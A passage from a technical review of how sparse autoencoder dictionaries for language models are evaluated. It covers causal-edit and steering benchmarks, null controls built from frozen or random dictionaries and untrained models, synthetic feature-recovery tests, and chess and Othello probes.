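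The table gives the share of correct predictions for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers. The SAEs came from the Gemma Scope release, and the researchers used a trained mask to choose both latents and neurons.

| What the swap should change | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Country of a city | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
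| Language of a city | 62% | 54% | 53% | 45% |
| Position of the correct answer | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Carried digit in addition | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

SAE latents did no better than neurons on any of these, and for a city's country they did no better than swapping the whole activation. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not give better units than neurons for locating known concepts. DAS usually did better than both, so most of these concepts have directions that can be separated more cleanly.

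This is fairly strong evidence about latent quality. If the dictionary had clean latents for a city's continent, the mask should have selected them and performed nearly as well as DAS. It is weaker evidence about coverage, since the SAE may contain the right latents but also have reconstruction errors that spoil the edit. DAS also trains on the kind of swap used in the test, so its directions show what an edit can achieve. Each direction may not correspond to a single concept in the model.

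The carried digit shows why a supervised comparison is necessary. Every method did badly on it, including DAS. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry digits at all, or may represent the carried digit in a way that no set of straight directions can capture. Either way, the SAE's 32% is no reason to think its dictionary is missing something other dictionaries could have learned.

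Non-linear methods may do better on some of these concepts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, entries that used non-linear functions to find the concepts improved substantially on earlier results. If the model represents some concepts non-linearly, a dictionary that adds up fixed directions may need many latents for each one, however wide it is.

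### Steering a model's writing

Steering is a looser test because it has no single right answer. Researchers increase a latent's activation while the model writes, and a judge decides whether the concept appears in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE steering with simpler ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models, and also compares how well each method detects concepts.

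They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from the public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without it. The detection test also included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, they applied each method while the Gemma model responded to ordinary instructions. A judge scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

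The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The score is zero if any rating is zero, as when a response is full of the concept but doesn't follow the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
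| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the result as a direction. This method beat the SAEs on both tasks, although it needs only a few labelled examples and almost no computation. Even a classifier that only counted words detected the concepts with an AUC of 0.914.

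The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of by their public descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So for many concepts the dictionary contained a good detector, but choosing by description selected a different latent. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs did poorly partly because of their latents' descriptions, which tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

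AxBench cannot measure coverage because its list of concepts comes from the dictionary. Each concept is listed because a person or model thought a latent represented it. A concept with no latent would never have been included, and deleting a latent before sampling would remove its concept from the test.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They took their concepts from user-added tags, such as "baseball", on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and matched them to latents in two Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 131,000 latents. A latent matched a tag well if it fired on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They chose a steering strength for each pair.

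On several forums, these latents steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, but worse than prompting overall. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their public descriptions, the scores were about as low as in the original study. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they are simpler than the old descriptions, but the SAEs closed most of the gap to prompting on the rating for including the concept.

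Filtering for latents that affect the output made only a modest difference. Latents chosen only for firing on the right posts often changed what the model wrote too. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detectors did not steer the model better. The way concepts were selected may explain the conflict, since Wu and colleagues had to use the best latent they could find for each concept they started with, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any tag without an excellent match.

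For the same reason, Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some concepts have a latent that can steer the model, but not that most do. They suggest that requiring 50 posts may favor popular topics, which a dictionary is more likely to have learned.

### When steering fails

A failure to steer is weak evidence that a concept is missing from the dictionary, because a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be poor for producing it. In AxBench, linear probes steered worse than the SAEs, even though the activations contained the concepts and the probes detected them with an AUC of 0.940.

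The label may be wrong, as many were in AxBench. The edit may be too weak to change the text or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. The judge can also be wrong, and Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly matched the label but scored zero on whether they included the concept.

The evidence that a dictionary lacks a concept is much stronger when a supervised method succeeds at the same layer, the dictionary reconstructs the activation well, and no small set of latents works even when researchers choose it with labelled examples. The original RAVEL result for language meets only the first condition, because the SAE's reconstruction error may have interfered and a classifier chose the latents by correlation.

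Steering can also succeed when the dictionary lacks a latent for the concept being tested. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for Asian cities but none for Tokyo. Raising that latent might make the model write about Tokyo because Tokyo is the Asian city it mentions most often. A judge looking for Tokyo would give the edit a full score, and nobody would notice the missing latent unless they also checked whether the same edit produced text about Seoul or Bangkok.

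## Scoring dictionaries that should have learned nothing

A null control is a dictionary that cannot have learned what a benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers score it the same way they score a trained dictionary. If both score 0.9, that score is no evidence of learning. The trained dictionary may still have learned a great deal, but showing that would require another measurement.

Guessing is a simpler baseline, but it is often too weak because it cannot show how much of a score comes from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from, or from patterns in text that any network's activations preserve.

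The right control depends on the claim. Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary tests whether training the SAE made a difference. But an SAE can also train well on the activations of a language model with random weights, so testing whether the model's own training made a difference requires comparison with an SAE trained on such a model.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. For each design they also trained three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens:

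- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder trains as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

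The paper's headline figures for the restricted versions are almost as good as those for trained SAEs, but no single version achieved all four. The figures are 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, which did much worse on explained variance and RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing.

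The table gives the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. The frozen decoder appears twice because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions uniformly in one version and from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations in the other. Matching the covariance gives the dictionary some information about the model before training starts.

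| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o mini tested readability by describing 200 latents from each dictionary, then judging 50 active and 50 random passages per latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder scored nearly as well as the trained SAE. In the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some latents in the restricted dictionaries still seemed to have abstract meanings, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

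### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder has almost no chance of finding the model's concepts. A latent can point exactly along a given concept's direction only if its random starting direction already has a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. They calculate that the probability that any of the 73,728 latents starts this close is below one in 10³¹⁵. They also found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, close to its final 0.86, when most of its directions had hardly moved. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may also work mainly by making small adjustments to random directions.

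The calculation is right about exact alignment, but a latent can learn a lot without it. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ a perpendicular direction that it learns, both of length 1. At the limit of the constraint, the latent's direction is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

because $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. If $u$ is the model's direction for Arabic script, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that concept.

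Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of a Gemma 2 2B activation, typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the direction for Arabic script. If training started from that latent and moved it toward the Arabic direction as far as the constraint allows, the cosine would rise to 0.67, far more than chance would produce.

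A latent with a cosine of 0.6 still matches its concept poorly. By itself it can reconstruct at most 36% of the concept's squared length, and it would fail the usual tests for recovering a true feature, which require a cosine of 0.7 or 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues can conclude from this version that good scores do not require accurate directions, but not that good scores require no learning.

Their own tests with tighter constraints suggest that the learned part matters:

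| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen, uniform) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Freezing the directions entirely lowers the RAVEL score from 0.72 to 0.56. Allowing a learned component of 0.31 recovers about three-quarters of that loss and about 60% of the lost explained variance. A component of that size is still 15 times the typical cosine between random directions, and removing it lowers the score. This weakens the original paper's interpretation of RAVEL's stability between 0.80 and 0.95 as a sign that the measure is insensitive to learning.

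Probing scores hardly change with the constraint because probes use the latents' activation values. The encoder computes those values, and all these versions have a trained encoder with about 170 million weights.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B after shuffling its decoder directions, so that each latent kept its activation values but added another latent's direction. Chanin also scored a dictionary with random encoder and decoder weights, setting its threshold so that about as many latents fired as in the original SAE.

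| Measure | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Readability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling had no effect on probing or readability, so neither measure can detect a bad decoder. Both need a random encoder as a null control. Freezing the decoder is slightly different from shuffling it, because the encoder trains alongside the frozen decoder and adapts to its directions, but it still doesn't provide a null control for either measure.

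### What survives when the relevant part is random

Reconstruction scores distinguish trained dictionaries from frozen ones. In all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made across designs, layers and models, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance than the frozen one. Absolute scores can still mislead, because a frozen dictionary's explained variance of 0.57 might look respectable to someone who did not know that its directions were random.

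Their case is strongest for probing. With one latent, the frozen encoder scored 0.64 and the trained SAE 0.72. Guessing scores 0.5, so the frozen encoder achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. In Chanin's test with five latents, the random dictionary achieved 68% of that advantage.

Random latents do well partly because the tasks involve large differences between texts. French and English passages, for example, probably have very different average activations. Almost any random direction will pick up a little of this difference, so even an untrained dictionary with tens of thousands of latents can contain a usable one.

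Readability is a better test than the soft-frozen results suggest. Chanin's random dictionary scored 0.694, slightly below the 0.71 for always answering "none". The trained SAE scored 0.790, only about 0.08 above that baseline, but the difference does reflect something the encoder learned. The soft-frozen decoder's high readability shows only that latents can be readable when their decoder directions are inaccurate.

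The RAVEL results depend on the layer. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, completely freezing either the encoder or the decoder lowered the score, and freezing the decoder lowered it more. At layer 19 and in Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and frozen versions mostly scored about 0.49. Making no edit scores about 0.5, so the trained dictionaries barely beat that baseline. Their similarity to the frozen ones in those cases is therefore little evidence of whether RAVEL can identify a good dictionary.

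Chanin's random dictionary scored far below 0.5, probably because its useless reconstructions made the model wrong about facts the edit was supposed to preserve. Such a dictionary is too easy to beat. The dictionary with a frozen encoder is a harder control because its trained decoder keeps the model partly working.

Korznikov and colleagues found a significant advantage for the trained SAE in 41 of their 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and RAVEL. Each version had only three runs, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good. The fully frozen results show that much of a typical probing score requires no learning, and that none of these scores means much without a baseline. They do not support the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs on every standard measure.

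### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and trained the SAEs normally. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. The second had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

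A stricter control replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word produced a different vector each time it appeared. This left nothing consistent for a latent to detect.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, and the noise control scored near chance. Trained and random versions differed more in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose readability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

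Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered was not useful for comparing them, because a random model predicts text badly with either its original activations or their reconstructions.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an SAE can find sparse structure in an untrained network. The first is that the structure is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few things present in the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

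$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so there is still sparse structure for an SAE to recover. The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, and SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely when the input was plain noise as when it had sparse structure. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

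The latents in random models were mostly simple. One latent in an untrained model fired on "trainers", whether the word meant sports coaches, medical training equipment or shoes. A latent like this is easy to describe, and its description is easy to test. In a discussion soon after the paper appeared, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one researcher argued that such single-token latents probably explain the similar scores. Another bet that latents from random networks would prove much worse on closer inspection.

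Heap and colleagues' own data support the first reply. For each latent, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation on its strongest passages. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed lower. Latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions appeared in the trained model, whereas in random models the scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

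So the readability scores for the random models were correct. A random network's activations do encode which token it received, and single-token latents describe that accurately. But the scores are averaged over latents, so a dictionary of single-token latents gets full credit whatever else the model represents.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) later found the same weakness using SAEs trained on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. Latents from the random copy could again get high detection scores. The two models differed in whether latents reappeared when the researchers trained another SAE from a different random start. The researchers counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it. About half the latents were stable in the trained model, but the share was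 far lower in the random one.

This test would also detect a soft-frozen decoder. If two soft-frozen latents with different random starts both learn as much as they can of the same concept, their cosine similarity with each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is too low to count as a match.

### Reporting scores against a control

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and comparing them separately on each measure. Training one of their SAEs took about 12 hours on a single GPU, so training one with all three controls would take about 48. An entirely random dictionary like Chanin's needs no training, only a threshold that gives it the right sparsity.

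A benchmark should publish the control's score next to the trained dictionary's, with the spread over several runs. The control needs the same width as the trained dictionary and a similar L0. It also has to be random in the part that the measure uses, which is the encoder for probing and readability. For RAVEL, both a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder are informative. To support a claim about what the language model learned, researchers also need an SAE trained on a randomised model.

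Where a supervised method gives an estimate of the best possible score, the result can go on a scale from the control to that best score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{control}}}$$

On RAVEL, SAEBench's estimate of the best score is 0.87. The trained SAE scores 0.72 and the control, a uniform frozen decoder, scores 0.56. The SAE therefore covers 0.16 of the 0.31 gap between the control and the best score, which gives an adjusted score of 52%. The adjusted score is 35% with the frozen encoder as the control and slightly negative with the soft-frozen decoder, so it means little unless the benchmark also reports the control and the raw scores.

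Subtracting a control's score does not make a measure more sensitive to missing concepts. If we delete the latent for Arabic script from a trained dictionary, the control's score stays the same, so the adjusted average changes only as much as the original average does. For labelled concepts, comparing one concept at a time would be more useful. If the best random latent detects French with 80% accuracy, a trained latent that also reaches 80% should not count as covering French, even if the dictionary beats its control on average.

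## Tests where the right answer is known

A null control can show that a dictionary has learned something, but to check whether it has learned the right concepts, researchers need activations whose concepts they already know. They can build artificial activations from directions they choose, study a network trained on a simple domain such as chess, or plant a secret in a language model and use the dictionary to look for it.

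### Making activations from a list

An experimenter starts with a list of true features, each of which is a direction, usually a random one. To make one activation, the experimenter decides at random which features are present, gives each of those a strength, and adds them up:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. If one feature points along (1, 0) with strength 2 and another along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). The experimenter trains an SAE on millions of these sums without giving it the list, then compares its latents with the list.

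One way to compare them is by direction. The best cosine match for a true feature is the highest cosine similarity that any latent has with it. Researchers average this over the features, or count the features that exceed a threshold such as 0.8. Two features can share the same latent under this rule. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents that by pairing each latent with at most one feature, using whichever pairing gives the highest total similarity:

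$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)} \lvert\cos(f_i, d_j)\rvert$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of true features and $d_j$ the direction of latent $j$.

Another way to score a dictionary is by when its latents fire. Each latent serves as a detector for the feature closest to it, with a precision, recall and F1 like those in the test with bird photographs. The dictionary's score is the average over its latents.

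### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

Suppose there are three true features with perpendicular directions: French, law and food. Every text involves two of them at strength 1, so it is about French law, French food or food law. The correct dictionary has a latent for each feature and uses two latents per text.

A different dictionary has one latent for each pair. Its French-law latent points halfway between French and law. The encoder gives it positive weights on French and law and a negative weight on food, so it fires on French law and stays at zero on the other two kinds of text. This dictionary also reconstructs every activation exactly, but it uses only one latent per text, with a value of 1.41. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its training loss is 0.14, compared with 0.2 for the correct dictionary, so training would favor the wrong one.

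The table also scores the correct dictionary after we delete its latent for food.

| Recovery score | Correct dictionary | Pair dictionary | Correct, food latent deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best cosine match | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Features recovered at a cosine of 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Features recovered at a cosine of 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
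| Recall | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The pair dictionary's recall is 50% because a latent matched to French fires on French law but not on French food. Its cosines are all 0.71, so lowering the threshold from just above that value to just below it raises recovery from 0% to 100%.

The dictionary without a food latent gets perfect MCC and F1 scores. F1 averages over latents, and MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller. Both scores measure latent quality, even though the complete list of true features is available. The average best cosine match falls because it averages over features, and no latent is near the food feature.

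### Frequent features first

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes an experiment on artificial data as well as its experiments with frozen dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four dictionary designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the total number of directions and the approximate number used in each activation.

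In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the features, though they explained about 67% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents on each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

The other version is more like natural text. The most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000, with the rest spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

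The frequencies explain part of this. The features have similar strengths, so each one's share of the variance again depends mainly on its frequency. The frequencies span 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features supplies a share of about

$$\frac{1 - 10^{-4.3q}}{1 - 10^{-4.3}}$$

of the variance. For the top 8% of features this is 55%, and for the top 43% it is 99%. A dictionary could therefore ignore more than half the list at a cost of about one percentage point.

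But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The three weaker designs explained 71% of the variance, but the features they recovered can account for only about 55%. Latents that match no true feature must have reconstructed some of the rest, as the pair latents do in the example. TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others but explained no more variance, so its reconstruction score could not have distinguished it from them.

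On real activations, frozen TopK dictionaries again got benchmark scores close to those of fully trained ones. This doesn't establish Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data, because a TopK SAE could have found more of the real model's concepts without scoring higher.

### A larger list with structure

Real concepts do not occur independently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of artificial data with two kinds of dependence between features. Some features form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be present only when "dog" is, and features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", never occur together. Other features have weaker correlations and only tend to occur together or apart.

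The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belong to 128 hierarchies. On average, 34 features are present at once. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that real SAEs also have fewer latents than their models have concepts. Training a dictionary takes 15–20 minutes on a single GPU, so they could train each of five designs five times at every sparsity level.

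No SAE design came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained enough information for a linear classifier to detect those features, but the SAEs failed to isolate it.

Raising L0 improved recall and reduced precision. Making the features more correlated raised the explained variance of most designs but slightly lowered their F1, as expected if latents were starting to stand for combinations like French law. When features varied more in strength, MCC improved while F1 fell for every design. A wide range of strengths makes the directions easier to learn but the features harder to detect, because it produces weak occurrences that an SAE can't tell apart from the overlap of other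 features.

An F1 of 0.88 does not mean that the dictionary covers 88% of the list. With 4,096 latents, even a perfect dictionary could have a clean latent for only a quarter of the features, and its MCC and F1 would both be 1. Suppose we average F1 over all 16,384 features instead, and give zero to any feature that is not the closest match for some latent. The best result then becomes at most

$$0.88 \times \frac{4{,}096}{16{,}384} = 0.22$$

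The benchmark also reports uniqueness, the number of different features that the latents match divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness is low when the latents all match the same few features, but again a dictionary can score perfectly while matching only a quarter of the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the dictionary narrow on purpose. An SAE with too few latents tends to blend several features into one, and they want designs that learn clean latents anyway. That goal is reasonable for latent quality, but to study coverage, one would also want to know which three-quarters of the listed features a dictionary leaves out.

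The ranking of designs is less settled than their small error bars suggest. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own four designs on the same data and scored them by average best cosine match. With 20 active latents, TopK was again the best, at 0.64, and Matryoshka the worst, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK, but in their runs Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on MCC and F1 at most sparsity levels. The two teams used different training settings and scores, and either difference could explain the conflicting rankings.

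### Good reconstruction from chance overlaps

An ordinary SAE computes the values of all its latents in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that this works well only when the latents' directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. On the activation (1, 0), the first latent gets a value of 1 and the second gets 0.8, although only the first is needed to reconstruct the activation.

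Their alternative uses Matching Pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. In the example, it picks (1, 0), which leaves nothing, so the second latent stays at zero. On images of handwritten digits, this design gave better reconstructions than four ordinary designs at every sparsity level. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off.

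Handwritten digits have no list of true features, so Costa and colleagues could not directly check whether those features were recovered. On SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of the five designs but scored poorly on MCC and F1.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap lowered explained variance for the other designs but raised it for Matching Pursuit, even as its recovery got worse. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlaps.

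After an algorithm has chosen a few latents, part of the activation remains unexplained, and a latent for an absent feature may happen to point slightly along that remainder. Random directions give a rough estimate of the effect. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.13 with it, so choosing that latent removes 0.13², or roughly 2%, of the remaining squared error. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.22 and the reduction about 5%. An algorithm that searches the remainder at every step will find these chance alignments, which improve the reconstruction even though the features are absent.

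### How far artificial results carry over

All these artificial datasets assume that every concept is a single direction with a variable strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as an advantage because SAEs are designed for that situation, so an SAE design that fails when the assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real model. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test.

The argument works only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways, and the data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions probably are harder. With that many random directions in so few dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. The figure in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues say that realistic data would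 be harder because real features are correlated, but they do not consider that real features may overlap less. Their recovery rate of 7–9% is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts a dictionary for a real model covers.

Nobody knows the right settings for a realistic version of these tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchies, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

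Success on artificial data is weaker evidence about language models than failure is. If some of a model's concepts form curves or surfaces, they have no single direction for a latent to match, and a design that recovers every artificial feature might still split them into pieces. But one artificial case where a dictionary reconstructs well and learns the wrong features is enough to show that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right ones, even if the case doesn't resemble a language model.

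### Chess and Othello

A network trained on a board game forms its own representations, but the rules of the game still supply correct labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models with 512-dimensional activations, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but a linear probe on the sixth layer can read the board position almost perfectly.

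For chess, the list has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a knight on f3". Othello has two kinds of piece, so its list has 128 properties. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, and gave each SAE two scores.

Their coverage score takes each property $g$ in the list $G$, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the results:

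$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_j F_1(\text{latent } j,\ g)$$

The board reconstruction score can use many latents for each property. The researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent that indicates a property with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predict that the property holds whenever any of its latents fires, and compare the predicted board with the real one. The table gives the best results.

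| Score | Linear probe | SAE on the trained model | SAE on an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Chess board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The SAEs did much better on board reconstruction because many latents fire on combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3. Suppose five latents each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and on nothing else. Each has perfect precision and a recall of 0.2, so the coverage score for that property is 0.33, even though the five together identify the knight every time. So whether the dictionary covers "knight on f3" depends on how many latents a person is willing to combine.

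Both scores average over concepts that the researchers chose before looking at the dictionary, so a missing concept can lower them. If the best latent for a knight on f3 has an F1 of 0.9 and the next best has 0.3, deleting the first lowers the coverage score by 0.6/768, or about 0.0008. As with probing, the loss is obvious only in the result for that property, which drops by two-thirds. Coverage gives rare and common placements equal weight, while board reconstruction gives rare placements less weight because it averages over positions. Both scores were higher for the dictionaries with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on L0 and loss recovered.

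The scores still need controls, because a latent can score well without detecting the property. The researchers also tested strategic properties, such as whether the player to move can give check. The best latent for this property had an F1 of 0.54 in the trained model and 0.52 in an untrained one. If 35% of positions have the property, a latent that fires on every position has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.52. The untrained model's best latent for whether the player still has a queen scored 0.93, because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on and the length of the move list shows how far the game has gone. For the same reason, the researchers left pieces on their starting squares out of the main scores. Including them raised the board reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer contains very little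 information about the board.

A dictionary can also score low because the list of concepts doesn't match what the model represents. The linear probe for forks, where one piece attacks two others, reached an F1 of only 0.68, so the chess model may not represent forks in a form that any sparse dictionary could find. Earlier work had shown that these models represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player to move, and that linear probes for "white" and "black" fail. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only positions where White was about to move, so that "mine" always meant White. If they had tested for white and black pieces on both players' turns, the dictionaries would have seemed to miss most of the board.

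### Two names in one sentence

Researchers can run a similar test on a full language model, using a single task that they understand well. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which parts of the model do this and what information they pass on.

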